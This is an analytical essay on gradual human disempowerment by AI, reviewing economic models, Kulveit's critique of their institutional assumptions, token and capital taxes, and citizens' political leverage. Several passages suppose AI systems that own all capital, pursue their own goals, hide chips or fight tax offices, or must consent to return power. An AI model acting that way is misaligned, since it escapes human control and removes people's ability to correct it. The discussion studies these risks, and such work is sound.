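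In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose measuring how much power different groups have to shape the development and use of AI. Their index could show that a few companies dominate everyone else, but it isn't designed to show whether people as a whole are losing control to AI systems.

### Delegation that people can take back

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence combined with a "permanent absence of realistic means to restore it". Having little influence today doesn't meet this definition, and neither does temporary delegation or dependence on AI by itself.

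By this definition, the economy in which people consume 700 out of 10,000 could be a success or a permanent catastrophe. If its owners can redirect the other 9,300 whenever they like, they have lost little by delegating. If nobody ever can, people have lost nearly all control over the future, even though they are ten times richer.

Permanence is a strict condition, and nobody can observe it directly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Their definition also excludes a loss of influence that ends after two centuries, although several generations would have lived and died under it.

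Researchers can more easily observe whether decisions handed to AI are becoming harder to take back. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might be: AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people might lose the necessary knowledge. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they learn things for themselves, but AI agents give them less reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, moderately accurate agents can make people better off, while very accurate ones make them worse off overall. The decline in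 knowledge can also reach a tipping point. In this case, losing an ability reduces people's welfare, so someone who cared only about welfare would still have a reason to protect that ability.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Such an assessment should separate the cost of doing without AI from the cost of giving it different instructions. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with its current AI system. It would earn 20 if people made all the decisions, and 95 if it switched to a rival system that followed the owners' new instructions. The firm depends heavily on AI, since doing without it would cost 80, but the owners still have a lot of control because changing course would cost them only 5. They would lose that control if no available system followed the new instructions, because they could then change course only by doing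 without AI and giving up the 80.

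## Which institutions do the economic models take for granted?

An owner can give her firm's AI system new instructions only if somebody enforces her right to do so. Models of automation mostly leave out this enforcement. They describe machines, wages and output, and assume that courts, property registers and tax offices will keep working as they do now. In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, argued that such assumptions make most economic modeling of a world with AGI irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, but that economists go wrong earlier, when they decide what to leave out.

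### Assumptions that used to be safe

Most models take secure property for granted. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having your name in a row of a database. The row is worth something only if the state has the force to back it, can keep track of who is doing what, and is willing to act as an independent referee. If officials can no longer follow what AI-run companies sell to each other, they may be unable to tell whether a company has cheated its shareholders, even if they want to help. So a model in which people live on dividends for centuries implicitly assumes that governments will remain able and willing to protect shareholders for that long.

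Economists also separate capital, which people own, from labor, the work they do. A tractor makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. A farmer can learn, but the supply of farmers can't grow quickly. A company can own and copy an AI system like capital, but the system learns and makes decisions like a worker.

The economist Jakub Growiec divides production into hardware and software instead. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), machines do the physical work, and people or AI systems supply the instructions. Once AI can supply all the instructions, they are plentiful and hardware is scarce. The income share of hardware, mainly chips and robots, then approaches 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero. This result depends on competition between software companies, but Growiec and his coauthors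 also expect natural monopolies in AI. If only one company had a program that could run the robots, it could charge nearly all the income the robots generated.

A model of competition also has to specify the number of competitors. Suppose ten firms can each make a product for $20 a unit, and buyers want 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. In a standard model where each firm chooses how much to sell, the price is about $27. With a single firm, it is $60. If all ten firms leave their decisions to copies of one AI system, and the copies coordinate, the market has ten legal competitors but could end up with the single firm's price. Courts face a similar difficulty, because they have to identify an AI agent before they can assign liability for what it did. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, which would give courts a unit they could identify and count.

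The government in these models usually has no interests of its own. It enforces contracts and spends any taxes it collects as the economist specifies.

### Ten assumptions at 60 percent each

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a calculation. Suppose an analysis relies on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse the result if it were wrong, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

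$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percent.

Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. A government that protects property well is also likely to be good at collecting taxes and keeping track of companies. Suppose institutions have an even chance of adapting well to AI. If they do, each assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 30 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is 17 percent.

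| Case | Chance that the analysis holds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent assumptions | 0.6% |
| Ten assumptions that depend on how well institutions adapt | 17% |
| Only three of the ten matter, and they are independent | 22% |
| All ten stand or fall together | 60% |

Dependence can also make things worse. Kulveit notes that some analyses rely on assumptions that contradict each other, and those can never all hold.

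A conclusion may also be true even though the analysis behind it fails. If each wrong assumption reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question, two wrong assumptions would cancel out, and the original answer would be right about half the time. A model with that record would be no better than a coin toss, but 0.6 percent would still not be the chance that its conclusion is true.

The argument therefore weakens some conclusions more than others. One commenter on the essay doubted that AI consumers or changeable preferences would undercut forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share. That seems right. If machines can do all the work and keep multiplying, labor's share falls toward zero (claim 1) whether the courts are honest or corrupt. But the common reassurance that people will live well on their capital depends almost entirely on the courts.

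### Would one disclaimer be enough?

Kulveit gave Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains and Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality as examples of work that relies on unstated assumptions. He put the chance that those assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for the forecast and one in a hundred for the essay.

A commenter replied that most of the objections to Trammell and Patel are worries that AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people don't want, or that the institutions of law, democracy and markets may break down. The commenter thought Trammell needed only to state briefly that he was assuming neither would happen.

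Kulveit answered that in a debate about distribution, it matters whom the AI is aligned to. The science foundation in his example, whose AI managers reinvest its income as the founder instructed, would satisfy the disclaimer completely, because the AI systems are obedient and the law works. The better the law protects property, the safer the foundation is from anyone who wants to redirect its money. Kulveit accepts that many of the problems go away if "aligned" means that all AI systems taken together serve humanity's good. But then the inequality that worries Trammell and Patel would probably go away too.

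Kulveit has the stronger argument in this exchange. A disclaimer would still be useful if it specified whose instructions the AI systems follow and who can change them.

Growiec also commented on the essay, generally agreeing with it and explaining why economists rarely write the papers Kulveit wants. He said that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to play it safe, so work on transformative AI is very hard to publish, while small modifications of established models get through much more easily. If he is right, the shortage of models with changing institutions is poor evidence that economists have considered the matter and found it unimportant.

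Kulveit's main example of an economist who avoids the mistake is Anton Korinek. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight challenges, including social and political stability and global AI governance as well as more familiar ones such as inequality and education. Korinek's later work on taxes models an economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital.

### Taxing an economy without workers

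Redistribution is the usual economic remedy for a falling labor share, but governments now raise much of their money by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a labor tax can raise as a share of output:

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\varepsilon\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is labor's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent when labor's share is 10 percent.

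While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which don't discourage saving if the rate stays constant. One version is a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text or other data that AI models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting it where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Cloud companies would check the token counts that AI companies report. If the check failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's workings.

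The checks and the standard rates both need methods that don't exist yet, and a company that runs an open model on its own chips could avoid the tax. The proposal's exemption for business use of AI also conflicts with one of its justifications. Irwin and colleagues defend taxes on automation partly because taxes would then no longer favor machines over workers. But they exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax.

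Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax as the least effective of the policies they compare. They treat it as a tax on the income of AI software, and they expect that software's share of income to vanish. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a tax on what households buy, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Under either view, a percentage tax on tokens would raise little if tokens became almost free.

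Lack of money is probably not the main obstacle to compensating workers for their losses from AI. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI's productivity determines both how much workers lose and how large a tax base is available to compensate them.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is much stranger. An AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of the output on goals of its own and reinvests the rest. Nobody can tax its spending, so the government takes a fraction $\tau$ of what remains and gives it to people. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest case, the best rate for people is

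$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the weight people put on next year's well-being compared with this year's. If $\beta$ is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

Suppose the entity has capital of 1,000, which would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax. A 4 percent rate gives people 48 in the first year, and the capital still grows by about 15 percent a year. A 20 percent rate gives them 240, but the capital shrinks by 4 percent a year. From the tenth year on, people receive more each year under the lower rate.

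Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI system that people didn't control would let them tax it, and suspects that taxation would mean little in such a world. In the model, if the entity is as patient as people are, paying the 4 percent tax forever is as bad for it as losing 62 percent of its capital once. If it could escape the tax permanently for less than that, by hiding its chips or fighting the tax office, it would do so. Even a 4 percent rate therefore assumes a government that can threaten the owner of the whole economy with enormous losses.

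Growiec and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They consider an economy where AI systems own a growing share of capital but respect human property, and another where AI systems take everything. In the second, they write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". Their analysis of particular policies assumes that people avoid that outcome.

### Living on a government that doesn't need you

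Redistribution can weaken people politically even if they stay in charge of the AI systems. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state funded by AI has less reason to heed its citizens. Taxing AI to support people would make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue.

A hypothetical government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on ordinary people's work and spending. If a quarter of those people revolt by refusing to work and pay taxes, it loses 20. After automation, it raises 1,000 a year, 990 from data centers and 10 from ordinary people, and it pays citizens 300. The same revolt would now cost it 2.5, while ending the payments would save it 300.

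A consumption tax doesn't restore the old relationship if people are spending government money. A government that gives someone $100 and adds a 25 percent tax to everything she buys gets $20 back, so it would be $80 richer if it gave her nothing.

Irwin and colleagues compare this situation to countries that live on oil revenue. They overstate the comparison when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that people can live comfortably under a government they can't vote out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive large resource revenues, but Norway's government still needs its people to work.

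Governments also support many people who do no paid work, including children and pensioners, so their support doesn't depend only on needing people's labor. Arbel and colleagues expect people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But voting protects people only if officials accept the result. A government that ignored an election today would risk strikes and disobedient soldiers, but it would risk much less if machines did the work and the policing.

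Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the taxes, so people also need a claim that would be hard to take away.

Ownership may be somewhat better than a yearly payment in this respect. Growiec and colleagues favor universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. People can't sell their holdings, because ownership would soon become concentrated again if they could, and the holdings' value grows automatically with the capital stock. A basic income has to be raised regularly, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against the increases. If a basic income starts at 20 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent, it falls below 4 percent of output within ten years. People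 could still buy more than twice as much as before, so they might not notice how small their share had become.

But a government also has to enforce rights to capital, and rights without votes give people no say in how the capital is used. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests taxing AI services and paying rebates, but it also aims to give people economic leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labor. Such leverage is a better target than income alone. For example, if data centers needed a license that lapsed unless citizens renewed it, people would again have something to withhold, provided that somebody could switch off the unlicensed data centers.

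*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. Some proposals try to protect politics more directly. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy*, for example, pairs tax and antitrust reform with public funding of election campaigns and limits on moving between government and industry jobs.

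### When owners decide whether to share

Some economists explain redistribution within the model instead of assuming that a planner chooses it. In *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2024), a few owners of capital have all the political power, but they still need customers. AI replaces skilled workers, so the middle class disappears. Everyone still buys necessities, but producers of some other goods have high fixed costs and may shut down without a large market, so automation harms many capitalists as well as workers. Saint-Paul asks whether the owners would then redistribute voluntarily.

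The owners may well disagree about transfers. Suppose a carmaker earns $10 on every $20 of sales. If he gives a customer $20 to spend on his cars, he loses $10. If a tax on food companies funds the gift instead, he gains $10, so carmakers would want such transfers and food companies would resist them. Owners also lose this motive for sharing if their firms can sell to each other or to AI systems instead of households. Redistribution by self-interested owners is therefore least reliable if claim 4 is true and production has shifted away from what people want.

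Fear of revolt gives owners another reason to share. If a revolt would destroy 30 percent of their income of 1,000, they would pay up to 300 to prevent it. If automated security cuts the expected damage to 1 percent, they would pay only up to 10. In the past, rulers who feared revolt sometimes extended the vote, partly because people didn't trust payments that might stop once the danger had passed. In this kind of model, people keep the transfers only if they secure lasting rights while they still pose a threat.

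### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that could interrupt them. These scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and they treat society as mostly passive. Jedlička instead expects organized resistance, like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Responses would also differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a political upheaval that the expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

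Jedlička's argument is only partly right as a criticism of the economic part. Kulveit and colleagues give mechanisms for adoption, including competition and the ease of copying AI, but they mostly don't explain what might slow or prevent it. Their claim that the loss is hard to reverse is the most vulnerable, because it requires people everywhere to fail to stop or undo the change. Jedlička's argument also weakens the assumption that firms will automate as fast as the technology allows. It has little effect on the wage models, which describe what happens if machines take over the work.

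Workers also lose the power to resist by striking as compute grows. In the town that delivers meals, a strike by all ten workers would halve output if compute only matched human labor, but would barely reduce it if compute were 1,000 times as large. Strikes are therefore most powerful early on, when wages may still be rising and fewer people see a reason to protest. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If unrest came too late, strikes would have little effect, and protesters would have to rely on votes, sabotage or force.
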